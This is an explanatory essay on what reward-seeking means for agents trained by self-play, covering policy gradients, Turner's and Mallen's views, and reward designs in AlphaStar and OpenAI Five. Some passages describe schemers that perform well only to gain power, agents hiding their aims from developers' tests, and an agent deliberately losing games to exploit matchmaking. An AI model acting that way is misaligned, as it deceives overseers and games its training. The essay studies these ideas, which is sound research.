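# What "pursuing reward" means for agents trained against opponents

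## Reward, self-play and what it is to pursue reward

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. An agent acts in an environment, a scoring rule assigns numbers to what happens, and a learning algorithm changes the agent so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Some of the method's best-known successes came from environments with an opponent. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go, learned by playing against itself.

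How well such an agent plays is a separate question from what it pursues. After millions of games, it may be pursuing the score, the win that the score records, or something that usually goes with winning, such as having more pieces. AI safety researchers care about the difference because an agent that pursues the score itself might get it in ways nobody intended.

### How reward changes a policy

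Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example of a game in which an agent can be trained against an opponent. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it picks actions. In modern systems this is usually a neural network, but here it can be just three probabilities, one per throw. *Reward* is the number that training assigns to an outcome, in this case +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. Suppose the agent starts by choosing each throw a third of the time, and its opponent throws rock 60% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 20%. The agent's average reward is then 0 for rock, 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 for paper, and 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 for scissors.

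The agent knows none of this in advance. It throws, and the algorithm adjusts it. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a long survey of the field, gives the standard adjustment for a family of algorithms called policy-gradient methods:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(G-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers inside the policy, $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability the policy gives to action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\eta$ is the step size. The last factor is the direction for changing $\theta$ to make the action more likely. $G$ is the *return*, the sum of rewards from that action to the end of the episode, often with later rewards weighted less. In a game of one throw, the return is just the reward. The baseline $b$ is usually the *value* of the situation, the average return the policy gets from there.

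An action becomes more likely when the return that follows it is higher than expected, and less likely when the return is lower. Suppose the policy has one adjustable weight per throw, a softmax converts the weights to probabilities, and the step size is 0.1. The baseline is 0, the evenly mixed policy's average return against this opponent. If the agent throws paper and meets rock, it gets +1, and its probability of throwing paper rises from 33.3% to 35.6%. If it had met scissors, the probability would have fallen to 31.1%. Paper meets rock three times as often as it meets scissors, so over many throws the policy drifts towards paper.

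Subtracting the baseline reduces noise without changing the average direction of learning, as Murphy shows. It also makes it easier to see that reward changes the policy to the extent that it was unexpected. An agent that nearly always throws paper against an opponent that nearly always throws rock expects +1, gets +1, and hardly changes.

Chess works the same way but with more steps. If the only reward comes at the end and later rewards count in full, every move in a won game has a return of +1, including the blunders. Only averaging over many games separates the moves that helped from those that didn't.

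The reward appears in the formula only as a multiplier. The rock-paper-scissors policy never receives it as an input. The algorithm uses the reward to update $\theta$ and then discards it.

### Playing against someone, and against oneself

Rock-paper-scissors is a *zero-sum game*, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Against the rock-heavy opponent, training pushes the agent toward the *best response*, the policy with the highest average reward against that opponent. Here the best response is to throw paper every time, which earns an average of 0.4 a game. The same policy would do badly against an opponent who favors scissors.

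A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players choose each option a third of the time. A player who does this averages 0 whatever the opponent does, and 0 is the most that either player can guarantee, which makes it the game's *minimax value*. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that one-shot, two-player zero-sum games like this one have a minimax solution. The equilibrium policy also averages 0 against the rock-heavy opponent, whereas always playing paper would average 0.4.

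In *self-play* the opponents are current or past copies of the agent. One network can play both *seats* (the side an agent plays in a given game, such as White) if the software presents the position from the point of view of the player to move. Murphy describes doing this for chess by swapping the two players' pieces in the input and applying the same policy. The learner can then treat its copy as part of the environment, so any single-agent algorithm will run. Self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games with no hidden information, such as chess. With hidden information, it may cycle instead and produce policies that a new opponent can easily exploit.

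### Does the agent come to want the reward?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, thinks the common textbook description of an agent as trying to maximise reward confuses what the algorithm does with what the trained agent pursues. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably picks reward without the task over the task without reward. If the task is eating pizza, a reward optimizer given that choice would take the reward and skip the pizza. The definition is about choices, so an agent can satisfy it without explicitly representing reward internally.

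Turner claims that reinforcement learning does not, in general, produce agents that aim at reward. Reward shapes the agent without becoming its aim. He imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. While the robot works, its network's computations concern trash and cans, and each button press strengthens the computations that led to the robot's actions. Suppose the robot later works out that button presses change it. Nothing has trained it to act for the sake of button presses, so it has no reason to seize the button. It may even have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would turn the robot into something that no longer puts trash away.

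One objection is that training selects for agents that get high reward. Turner answers that it selects just as hard for whatever always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but the animals it produced do not aim at genetic fitness. Turner's answer seems right, but it shows only that selection doesn't make reward a more likely aim than the things that accompany it, not that reward is a less likely one.

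Certain algorithms have also been proven to find the reward-maximising policy, but Turner points out that the proofs assume conditions no real agent meets. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so real agents don't explore that way and may never try seizing the button.

The essay is narrower in scope than its title suggests, because a note Turner added in September 2023 restricts it to model-free policy-gradient training. This training adjusts the policy directly, as in the formula above, without learning a model of the environment to plan with. PPO and REINFORCE are two widely used examples. Turner suspects that the main lessons carry over to other methods but allows that the choice of algorithm might matter. There is a separate dispute about how far the argument applies to AlphaZero, which searches ahead through possible moves. In 2025 Turner also conceded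 that he had not accounted for language models learning to think about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, which may then strengthen those thoughts.

*When is reward ever the optimization target?* gives a counterexample that holds even within the narrowed scope. It describes a network trained by REINFORCE in a world where the action that works occasionally changes. The network learns to switch actions after five failures. Its weights then amount to a probabilistic model of the world plus a rule for maximizing reward under that model. Reward is the target of this inner procedure, even though the outer algorithm does not represent an environment. The example requires a network that can observe its own failures, which many game-playing agents can do but the three-probability policy above cannot.

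### The case that reward-seeking fits

In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026, Alex Mallen asks which motivations would produce the behaviour that training keeps. He argues that reward-seeking is a natural candidate because it is simple and has no unused parts. It is a single goal that applies in every context, and training reinforces widely applicable patterns of thought more often. By contrast, a "schemer", an AI that performs well in training only to gain power for some long-term goal, needs extra reasoning to link good performance to that goal and to recognise when to stop performing. If training never uses the reasoning about when to stop, that reasoning may fade.

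Mallen's main point is that these grounds favour a whole family of agents, which he calls *fitness-seekers*. A fitness-seeker pursues influence on the AI's behaviour in deployment, or something close to it in the chain of causes that leads there, such as reward. An agent might want reward for the whole episode, or only the return that follows its current action. In a game with a single reward at the end, both goals lead to the same moves, so training cannot favour one over the other. An agent might also want to be the system that the developer deploys, even if that means giving up reward. Mallen uses "reward-seeker" broadly, to include agents that want something just upstream of the reward number, such as performing well by the training criteria. One variant in his appendix involves rivals, since the agent wants its reward to be high relative to what other attempts at the same problem receive.

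Mallen calls it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise, and he expects real motivations to be mixtures. He also describes a competing possibility, which he calls a kludge, in which a patchwork of narrower motives produces the same high-scoring behaviour. This is close to what Turner expects. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, the essay in which Mallen introduced his term, treats reward-pursuit and Turner's chiselled patterns as rival hypotheses. It justifies both in the same way, since an agent with either would behave in ways that reinforcement learning preserves.

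The two men disagree about less than their titles suggest. Both accept that good behaviour in training doesn't settle what the agent's motive is. They disagree about which motive training reaches first or preserves, and the breadth of training looks like the crux. Turner grants that if an agent must both solve mazes and write sonnets, every task may reinforce thoughts about reward, while only mazes reinforce thoughts about mazes. This argument has little force for an agent that plays only chess. Winning applies in every game it plays, just as reward does, so a preference for simple, general goals gives no reason to expect one motive over the other.

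### Telling goals apart

Two possible goals can be told apart in a situation where they lead to different behavior. An agent's *learned goal* is whatever its choices aim at when things that coincided in training no longer coincide. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) retells the standard illustration, in which an agent earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. Its behavior in training could not show whether it was pursuing the coin or the right-hand end of the level, but its behavior when the coin is placed elsewhere can.

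Turner's definition is a test of this form that separates pursuing reward from pursuing the task. In rock-paper-scissors, one could announce that the loser now gets the +1. An agent that understands the announcement and starts throwing to lose was pursuing reward, while one that understands it and keeps throwing to win was pursuing winning. A policy that cannot take in the new rule will also play as before, so its persistence is not evidence of either goal. Retraining the agent under the new rule and watching it learn to lose would not help, because the update would push any agent toward losing, whatever it had wanted beforehand.

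With more capable systems, the test gets harder to run. Mallen discusses "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer an AI control over its own training in a sealed-off setting and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A reward-seeker should accept if it believes the offer, but it may well not believe it. An agent whose real aim is to be deployed would decline in order to hide that aim. Reading the model's written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. Turner's follow-up, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, points out that a model which writes that it should do something "to get higher reward" might mean several different things.

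All these tests take for granted that one can say, at least in outline, what getting reward would involve. For the trash robot that is easy: the motion that earned a button press yesterday will earn one tomorrow. Self-play takes this away. Write $r(a,b)$ for the reward when the agent throws $a$ and the opponent throws $b$. The average reward for throwing $a$ is

$$\bar r(a)=\sum_b \pi_{\text{opp}}(b)\,r(a,b)$$

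and the opponent's policy $\pi_{\text{opp}}$ sits inside the sum. Murphy gives the corresponding formula for games of many moves, where what follows an action depends on everyone else's policy, so that the environment each agent faces keeps shifting while the rules stay fixed.

Paper was worth 0.4 against the rock-heavy opponent. The same throw is worth 0 against a copy that also throws only paper, and −1 against a later copy that has learned to answer with scissors. In self-play, the agent's own learning causes this change, because the agent is its own opponent. A reward-seeker would have to give up paper as soon as scissors became common, whereas an agent that had only acquired a preference for throwing paper would not. The two would have behaved alike for as long as rock was common.

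## Three ways a reward can depend on an opponent

"Reward relative to opponents" can refer to at least three arrangements. With *outcome reward*, the score depends only on how the game ends, which the opponent influences. With *comparative reward*, the score is calculated partly from another player's results, as when an agent's reward is its own points minus its rival's. With *results-based matchmaking*, the score can be just +1 for a win, but the training system uses the agent's past results to decide which opponent it plays next.

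### Outcome reward

Chess, Go and rock-paper-scissors normally use outcome reward. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always throws rock averages 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4 a game against an opponent that throws 20% rock, 20% paper and 60% scissors. Against an opponent that throws 20% rock, 60% paper and 20% scissors, it averages 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. The reward function is the same in both matches. Rock against scissors is still worth +1, but it comes up less often in the second.

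Treating the opponent as part of the environment, as self-play does, makes this precise. Let $T(s'\mid s,a,b)$ be the probability, under the rules, that the game moves from position $s$ to position $s'$ when the agent does $a$ and the opponent does $b$. For an opponent with a fixed policy, Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, folds that policy into the rules:

$$T_{\text{opp}}(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \pi_{\text{opp}}(b\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a,b)$$

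This leaves an ordinary single-agent problem with new transition probabilities, whose best policy is the best response to the opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, $s'$ is the pair of hands shown at the end. An agent that throws rock reaches "rock against scissors" with probability 0.6 against the scissors-heavy opponent and 0.2 against the paper-heavy one.

Garrido-Merchán's general version also averages the reward over the opponent's actions, because in some games the reward depends on the opponent's action as well as the resulting position. This averaging changes nothing when the final position determines the reward, as it does here if the position includes both hands. So whether "the reward changed" when the opponent changed depends partly on what "the reward" refers to. One can say that rock's average reward fell from 0.4 to −0.4, or that the reward for each outcome stayed the same and the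 odds changed. The second description is more useful for discussing goals because it separates what the designers chose from what the opponent does.

If the opponent has a memory, the position must also include what it remembers. For example, if the opponent always throws whatever would have beaten the agent's previous throw, the position must include the agent's previous throw. If the agent can't observe what the opponent remembers, the single-agent problem has hidden information.

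In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues used this reduction to attack agents that other researchers had trained by self-play. In one of their games, a simulated humanoid robot has to run past another that tries to block it. They froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it with a standard single-agent algorithm. The new blocker won 86% of games against this runner, compared with 47% for the ordinary blocker trained by self-play, after less than 3% of the training that the runner had received. It never stood up, but lay on the ground in contorted positions that, when the runner observed them, made its network choose bad actions.

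To check this explanation, they blinded the runner by fixing its reading of the blocker's position at a typical starting value. Against the ordinary blocker, the blind runner lost 78% of games, compared with 47% for the sighted runner. Against the blocker on the ground, the blind runner won 99% of games, while the sighted runner had lost 86%. Which runner gets more reward therefore depends on the opponent, even though the reward function never changed. The value of a position also depends on the opponent, since lying on the ground works very well for a blocker against the sighted runner and very badly against the blind one.

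One kind of value does not depend on the opponent. In *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning*, DiGiovanni and Zell (2021) remark that "optimal" self-play does not appear to be well defined, and they list several benchmarks used instead. One is the average reward of the best response to a given opponent. Another is the security value, which in a two-player zero-sum game is the minimax value. The security value depends only on the rules and the reward function. For example, a chess endgame that is a draw with best play still counts as a draw under this measure, even if the agent's current opponent always blunders it and the agent can expect a reward of nearly +1.

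Garrido-Merchán points out that the reduction is exact only for frozen opponents. When the opponent also learns, the standard convergence guarantee for Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the return of each action, no longer applies. In self-play with outcome reward, the reward function and the minimax values stay fixed, but the value of a position against the current opponent changes, and the ranking of policies can change too.

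### Comparative reward

OpenAI Five is the best-known example of an agent whose reward includes its opponent's results. In April 2019 it beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes collect gold and experience, fight each other and try to destroy the other side's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) lists all the rewards. Each hero got 5 when its team won, −1 for dying, 0.006 per unit of gold gained, and between 2.25 and 4.5 when its team destroyed a tower. The reward for killing an enemy hero was −0.6, because a kill already brings a lot of gold and experience and the designers wanted to reduce the total reward for a kill.

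They then subtracted the enemies' average. If $\rho_i$ is what hero $i$ earned from the list, its reward after the subtraction was

$$r_i=\rho_i-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{enemies}}\rho_j$$

Suppose a hero gains 500 gold, worth 3.0 on the list. If the enemy heroes gained 500 each over the same period, the hero's reward is 0. If they gained 700 each, it is 3.0 − 4.2 = −1.2. Each hero gets +5 for a win and −5 for a loss. The designers included the subtraction because only one team can win, so whatever helps one team hurts the other. Without it, two teams that left each other alone and gathered gold would both have earned high rewards.

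The designers also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. Heroes become so powerful late in the game that late rewards would otherwise have far outweighed early ones. A setting called "team spirit" blended each hero's reward with its team's average. The designers raised it from 0.3 to 1 during training. At 1, all five heroes on a team shared rewards equally, and each hero's reward depended on the results of all ten heroes in the game.

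The other items on the list were meant to speed up learning, since the stated aim was to win. In a smaller experiment, Berner and colleagues rewarded only the result of the game. The agent still learned to beat a hand-coded bot consistently, but it needed much more play.

Someone with a complete record of a game could compute OpenAI Five's reward without knowing anything about the rest of training, because the rival's results come from that same game. The formula stayed the same apart from minor tweaks when the game's publisher changed the rules. The opponent changes how much reward a given achievement brings, so gaining 500 gold does not by itself show that a hero is doing well.

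When a reward depends on comparison with other games, the reward function itself changes during training. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (Schmidt, Moran and colleagues, 2020) describes a version of AlphaZero that works this way. Schmidt and colleagues wanted a program that wins quickly, which AlphaZero has no incentive to do because a slow win earns as much as a fast one. To avoid having to choose the size of a speed bonus, they set the reward to the fraction of recent self-play games that had ended worse for the same side. Their test game had two kings on a 3×9 board, each trying to capture the other or reach the far end, and they compared each result with the last 125 games.

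Under this rule, a win in 11 moves might beat 70% of recent games early in training and earn 0.70. Later, when the program wins faster, the same win might beat only 40% of recent games and earn 0.40. The order of outcomes stays fixed, so a faster win always earns at least as much as a slower one.

The ranking of policies can still change, because a policy's expected reward is an average over its possible outcomes. Suppose a player can choose between a certain win in 11 moves and a risky line that leads half the time to a win in 7 and half the time to a loss. Early on, the quick win might earn 0.95, the slow win 0.70 and the loss 0.20. The safe line is then better, since the risky one averages 0.575. Later the rewards might be 0.90, 0.40 and 0.10, which makes the risky line better, with an average of 0.50.

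AlphaZero's network normally predicts the expected reward from a position, but these predictions would become inaccurate as the reward function changed. Schmidt and colleagues instead had their network predict the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, along with the number of moves remaining. They then converted those predictions to rewards using the current reward function. With this change, their program learned optimal play on the small board in about as much time as AlphaZero.

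A language model's reward could be its win rate against a reference model, with a judge picking the better of two answers. As long as the developers keep the reference model and the judge fixed, the win rate is just the average of an outcome reward against one frozen opponent. If they swap in a stronger reference model, the same answer that used to win 80% of comparisons might win 30%.

Rating gain would be a stranger reward still. Under the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, a player's rating $R$ changes after each game by

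$$\Delta R=K\,(S-E),\qquad E=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_{\text{opp}}-R)/400}}$$

where $S$ is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, $E$ is the score that the two ratings predict, and $K$ sets the size of the adjustment. Against a player with a rating 400 points lower, $E$ is 1/1.1, or 0.909. With $K=32$, a win then brings 32 × 0.091 = 2.9 points, while a draw costs 13.1 and a loss 29.1.

| Opponent's rating | Predicted score | Win | Draw | Loss |
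|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 lower | 0.909 | +2.9 | −13.1 | −29.1 |
| Equal | 0.500 | +16.0 | 0 | −16.0 |
| 400 higher | 0.091 | +29.1 | +13.1 | −2.9 |

Against any one opponent, a win is still worth more than a draw, and a draw more than a loss. But a draw with a much stronger opponent is worth more than a win over a much weaker one.

If the ratings are accurate, a player's average score against each opponent equals the predicted score, so its expected rating gain is zero whether it plays weak opponents or strong ones. Being more skilled doesn't help either, since a world champion and a beginner with stable ratings both average zero. Over a whole career, the gains add up to the final rating minus the starting one, so an agent rewarded this way would get reward by improving, and only until its rating caught up with its skill.

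The exception is when ratings are wrong. Suppose an opponent has the same rating as the agent but is really 100 points weaker. The agent's true expected score is then 0.64 instead of 0.5, and it gains 4.5 points a game on average. An agent that could choose its opponents could raise its rating by picking overrated ones, at least until the ratings adjusted. Some errors would remain even after more games, because Elo gives each player a single number, which can't represent a cycle where A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

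### Opponents chosen by results

AlphaStar, a DeepMind system, reached Grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. Its basic reward was +1 for winning a match, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Choosing its opponents was more complicated. In StarCraft, strategy A can beat B, and B can beat C, while C beats A, so an agent trained by plain self-play can cycle through strategies. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe a "league" that prevents this by saving frozen copies of the agents throughout training and using them as opponents. After 44 days, the league had almost 900 players.

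Picking opponents from the league at random would waste many games on players that the agent already beats. The league therefore matched an agent with frozen player $B$ with probability

$$P(B)=\frac{f(w_B)}{\sum_C f(w_C)},\qquad f_{\text{hard}}(w)=(1-w)^p$$

where $w_B$ is the agent's probability of beating $B$, the sum runs over all the candidates, and the positive exponent $p$ controls how strongly the rule favours hard opponents. A player that the agent always beats has a weight of zero and drops out. The league also had an alternative weighting, $f_{\text{var}}(w)=w(1-w)$, which favours opponents near the agent's own level and suits agents that are losing too much to learn from their games.

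Under the $f_{\text{hard}}$ rule, an agent can improve against one opponent, get no worse against any other, and still earn less average reward. Suppose there are two candidate opponents, the agent beats one 60% of the time and the other 20%, and $p$ is 2. The weights are 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.8² = 0.64, so the agent plays the easier opponent in a fifth of its games and wins 28% overall. Now suppose it learns to beat the easier opponent 90% of the time and still beats the harder one 20% of the time. The easier opponent's weight falls to 0.01, so the agent rarely plays it, and the overall win rate drops to 21%.

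This could not happen with a frozen opponent or a fixed mixture of frozen opponents. For any fixed set of weights, the league behaves like a single opponent that secretly draws a policy at the start of each match, so Garrido-Merchán's reduction still applies. Here the reward function and the value of a position against any particular league member stay fixed, but the average over matches changes because the agent's own results keep changing the weights. Vinyals and colleagues say they intended this. They wanted an agent that could beat everyone in the league, and a high average win rate can hide a weakness that a rare opponent would exploit.

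An agent that aimed to maximize its total reward over many matches could deliberately lose some games to the easier opponent so that the rule kept matching them. In the example, winning 60% of those games earns more total reward than winning 90%. AlphaStar's training should not have encouraged this, because the algorithm credits an action only with what happens later in the same match, and within a match winning is always better than losing. An agent that already understood the matchmaking and cared about future matches could still have a reason to lose deliberately.

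The league trained 12 agents at once, in three roles:

- Three *main agents*, one for each of the game's playable races, were the ones that DeepMind intended to use. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past league members chosen by the weighting rule. The remaining 15% went to old main agents that they could no longer beat and to past main exploiters.
- Three *main exploiters* trained to beat the current main agents. One that was winning less than 20% of the time could practise against earlier versions first. Once an exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the system saved a copy to the league and reset the exploiter to its starting point, a network trained to imitate human players.
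- Six *league exploiters* looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. They played against all its past members, and each had a 25% chance of a reset whenever the system saved a copy.

All 12 agents got the same +1 for a win, but they were under pressure to learn different things. A main exploiter could succeed with a single trick that no main agent could counter, even if the trick would fail against everyone else. A main agent needed a style of play that held up against all the exploiters' tricks, past and present. As training went on, the main exploiters became less successful and the main agents did better against a separate set of test opponents. Matchmaking doesn't fully explain the difference between the roles, because the main agents were also never reset and earned some extra reward for following strategies taken from human games.

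Later researchers have kept the basic arrangement. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists refinements of league training from 2020, 2021 and 2024, and *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) starts from the same three roles and tries to reduce the amount of data needed for training. The idea also works without a conventional opponent. Murphy describes "setter-solver" training, in which one agent designs tasks for another and makes them harder as the other improves. The solver can get steadily better while its success rate stays flat.

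OpenAI Five combined all three kinds of dependence. It got a reward for winning, its designers subtracted the enemy team's rewards from its own, and 20% of its games were against past versions of itself chosen by how they had fared. Each past version $i$ had a quality score $q_i$, and the system picked it with probability $p_i$ proportional to $e^{q_i}$. When the current agent beat that version, the score fell by $0.01/(N p_i)$, where $N$ is the number of past versions, and when the current agent lost, the score stayed the same. Dividing by $p_i$ compensates for some versions playing less often, so on average a version's score fell at a rate that depended only on how often the current agent beat it. As a result, the system gradually stopped picking versions that the agent beat easily and kept picking those that could still win. In the other 80% of games the latest version played itself, and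 the two teams' rewards summed to zero however well they played.

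## What self-play training improves when average reward cannot rise

An agent that plays a zero-sum game against copies of itself earns the same average reward throughout training, even if its play improves enormously. In games against its own latest version, OpenAI Five averaged the same reward when its heroes had barely learned to walk as when it could beat world champions.

### Why average reward stays at zero

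Write $J(a,b)$ for the average return of policy $a$ against policy $b$. The letters stand for whole policies here, not for single throws. A game is *symmetric* if both players face the same choices and payoffs, as in rock-paper-scissors. Chess isn't quite symmetric, because White moves first, but it becomes so if each pair of policies plays from both seats and $J$ averages the two results. In a symmetric zero-sum game, whatever $a$ gains from $b$, $b$ loses to $a$:

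$$J(a,b)=-J(b,a)$$

Now put the same policy in both places. The equation becomes $J(a,a)=-J(a,a)$, and only zero equals its own negative, so

$$J(a,a)=0$$

This is true of a perfect player, a beginner and a program that moves at random. No policy earns more than another against itself.

The learning algorithm can still improve the policy because it doesn't try to raise $J(a,a)$. It holds the copy on the other side fixed and raises the return against that. With $\bar\theta$ as a frozen copy of the policy's adjustable numbers $\theta$, the update is

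$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta,\bar\theta),\qquad \bar\theta=\theta \text{ at the start of the step}$$

Self-play training takes the gradient with respect to the learning agent's policy only and holds the opponent's policy fixed. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (Zhong, Zhou and Peng, 2020) gives the policy-gradient version, in which the estimated return of each action depends on that fixed opponent.

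*Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) proves that an algorithm that accounted for $\theta$'s effect on both players would learn nothing in a symmetric zero-sum game, because its gradient would be exactly zero. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose the copy in seat 1 throws paper and the copy in seat 2 throws rock. Ordinary self-play makes paper more likely, because it got +1, and rock less likely, because it got −1. An algorithm that raised seat 1's return by adjusting both copies would make both throws more likely, because both contributed to seat 1's win. But the reverse game, with rock in seat 1 and paper in seat 2, is equally common. Seat 1 loses that game, so the algorithm makes both throws less likely by the same amount, and the changes cancel on average.

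Suppose a policy throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. Against a copy of this policy, paper averages 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, rock averages 0 and scissors averages −0.25. An ordinary update therefore shifts probability from scissors to paper. If the new policy throws 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, it beats the old policy by an average of 0.3 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.025 per game. Then a copy of the new policy becomes the opponent, and the average return goes back to 0.

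In self-play, "training selects for high reward" means only that each update favours whatever did better than nearby variants against the current opponent. Whether many such updates produce a better player depends on the game.

### Games with a single scale of strength

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, worked out when they do. They treat a game as a function $\phi(v,w)$ that takes two agents and returns the margin by which the first beats the second, for instance its probability of winning minus one half. They call the game *transitive* if every agent has a rating $f$ and the margin is just the difference:

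$$\phi(v,w)=f(v)-f(w)$$

Here $f$ measures an agent's strength, which cannot be read from its self-play reward. An agent that improves from 3.0 to 3.1 beats its previous version by 0.1 and then ties with its new copy. The reward is the agent's rating minus the opponent's, so the change that helps the agent most against one opponent also helps it most against every other. Each self-play update increases $f$, even though the average reward stays at zero.

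In a game like this, any fixed opponent would do just as well for training. Real win rates level off, however, because they cannot exceed 100%. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore also consider games where the margin is a rising function of the rating difference, as in the Elo formula. The best direction for improvement is still the same against every opponent, but the size of the learning signal now depends on the rating gap. Under Elo, a small gain in rating changes the expected score most against an equal, which self-play always supplies. The same gain has about a third of that effect against an opponent 400 points weaker, and about a twenty-fifth when the gap is 800 points.

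Go seems to be close to this case. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) describes QZero, a program that learned Go from self-play while separate evaluators matched its latest network against earlier ones. Its progress curve was nearly straight, with no sign of levelling off. But the curve measures strength against earlier versions of QZero, and Go is not fully transitive. *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (Cebra and Strang, 2024) notes that some Go-playing agents defeat superhuman programs but lose to amateurs, whom those programs beat.

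Most games have both a transitive part and a *cyclic* part, and Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of this kind is the sum of the two. In the cyclic part, each agent's wins and losses average out to zero. An agent's rating in the transitive part is its average margin against all the agents under consideration.

Suppose A beats B by 0.4, B beats C by 0.4, and A beats C by only 0.2. Counting a tie with itself, A averages 0.2, B averages 0 and C averages −0.2. Subtracting the margins that these ratings predict leaves the cyclic part:

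| Match | Actual margin | Predicted by ratings | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B against C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C against A | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

The remainder is a small game of rock-paper-scissors. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* defines a transitive game more loosely, requiring only that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. These three agents meet this definition, so a game can have a cyclic part even when its agents can be ranked consistently.

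The ratings also depend on which agents are in the pool. If the pool has five identical copies of C instead of one, A still averages 0.20, but B's average rises from 0 to 0.23. B now has a higher rating than A, although A still beats it by the same margin. In a purely transitive game this reversal can't happen, because changing the pool moves everyone's rating by the same amount. In other games, calling one agent stronger than another partly reflects a choice about which opponents they should be able to beat.

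### Improvement that goes round in a circle

Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate the opposite extreme with the *disc game*. Each agent is a point $(v_1,v_2)$ in a disc, which can have radius 1, and the margin is

$$\phi(v,w)=v_1w_2-v_2w_1$$

Suppose the current agent is $w=(1,0)$. The margin against it is $-v_2$, so the best response is the point in the disc with the lowest $v_2$, which is $(0,-1)$ and wins by 1. Repeatedly taking the best response to the newest agent then gives $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$, and finally $(1,0)$, where training began.

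Each agent in this sequence beats its predecessor by 1, the largest margin in the game. It ties with the agent two steps back and loses by 1 to the agent three steps back. After four rounds of the largest possible improvement over the previous agent, the newest agent is no stronger than the first.

Training normally takes smaller steps, which makes the circle harder to notice. If each update moves the agent 10 degrees clockwise around the rim, each new agent beats the previous one by sin 10°, or 0.17, and beats the agent nine steps back by 1, the maximum. The margin then shrinks until the new agent ties with the one 18 steps back and loses to the one 19 steps back. A researcher who compared each agent only with its last dozen predecessors would see steady progress, and could fit Elo ratings that kept rising.

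Cebra and Strang show that this is a general feature of comparing similar agents. In games where small changes to an agent change its results smoothly, a single rating scale describes the results of a sufficiently concentrated population almost perfectly, provided that some small change would beat the typical member. Halving the population's spread cuts the squared size of the transitive part of its results to a quarter, and that of the cyclic part to a sixteenth or less. The exception is a population gathered around an equilibrium in the interior of the space of policies. No small change has a first-order advantage there, so cycles can persist however similar the agents are. Away from such an equilibrium, recent checkpoints will tend to line up in order of strength in the disc game as they do in Go, so a tidy ranking among them is weak evidence that training is moving agents up a global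 scale.

Zhong and colleagues observed the circling in training runs. When agents practised against the latest opponent in rock-paper-scissors and in matching pennies, a similar game with two choices, their move probabilities circled the equilibrium without settling. Agents came close to equilibrium when several pairs trained together and each agent practised against whichever opponent in the group was currently hardest for it.

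More realistic games need a wider set of test opponents. *ShuttleArena* (2026), a simulated badminton environment, tests each saved policy over 200 rallies against each opponent in a fixed pool, enough to estimate a win rate near 50% to within about 7 percentage points. In this environment, a policy can do well against recent opponents but still be vulnerable to an older style. After training switched from recent opponents to a broader selection, later policies had high win rates against many earlier ones.

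### A collapse that self-play did not reveal

*Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) reports a case where an agent got much worse while its self-play results looked healthy. Two agents move at the same time on a 10×10 grid, and each paints the tile it stands on. An agent can also use a step to lock its tile so that its rival can't repaint it. Whoever owns more tiles after 250 steps wins. Each agent had its own network and trained with PPO. The reward was 0.1 per tile gained, 0.5 per new lock, and +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end.

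Singh's first agent won only 26.8% of its games against an opponent that moved at random, even after 84,000 games of training. Singh traced this to five implementation mistakes. One of them gave the bonus for a lock again at every later step, so it outweighed every other reward. With the mistakes fixed, an agent reached a 73.5% win rate against the random opponent by game 8,000, but that rate fell to 21.6% by game 12,000. Over those 4,000 games, its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50%.

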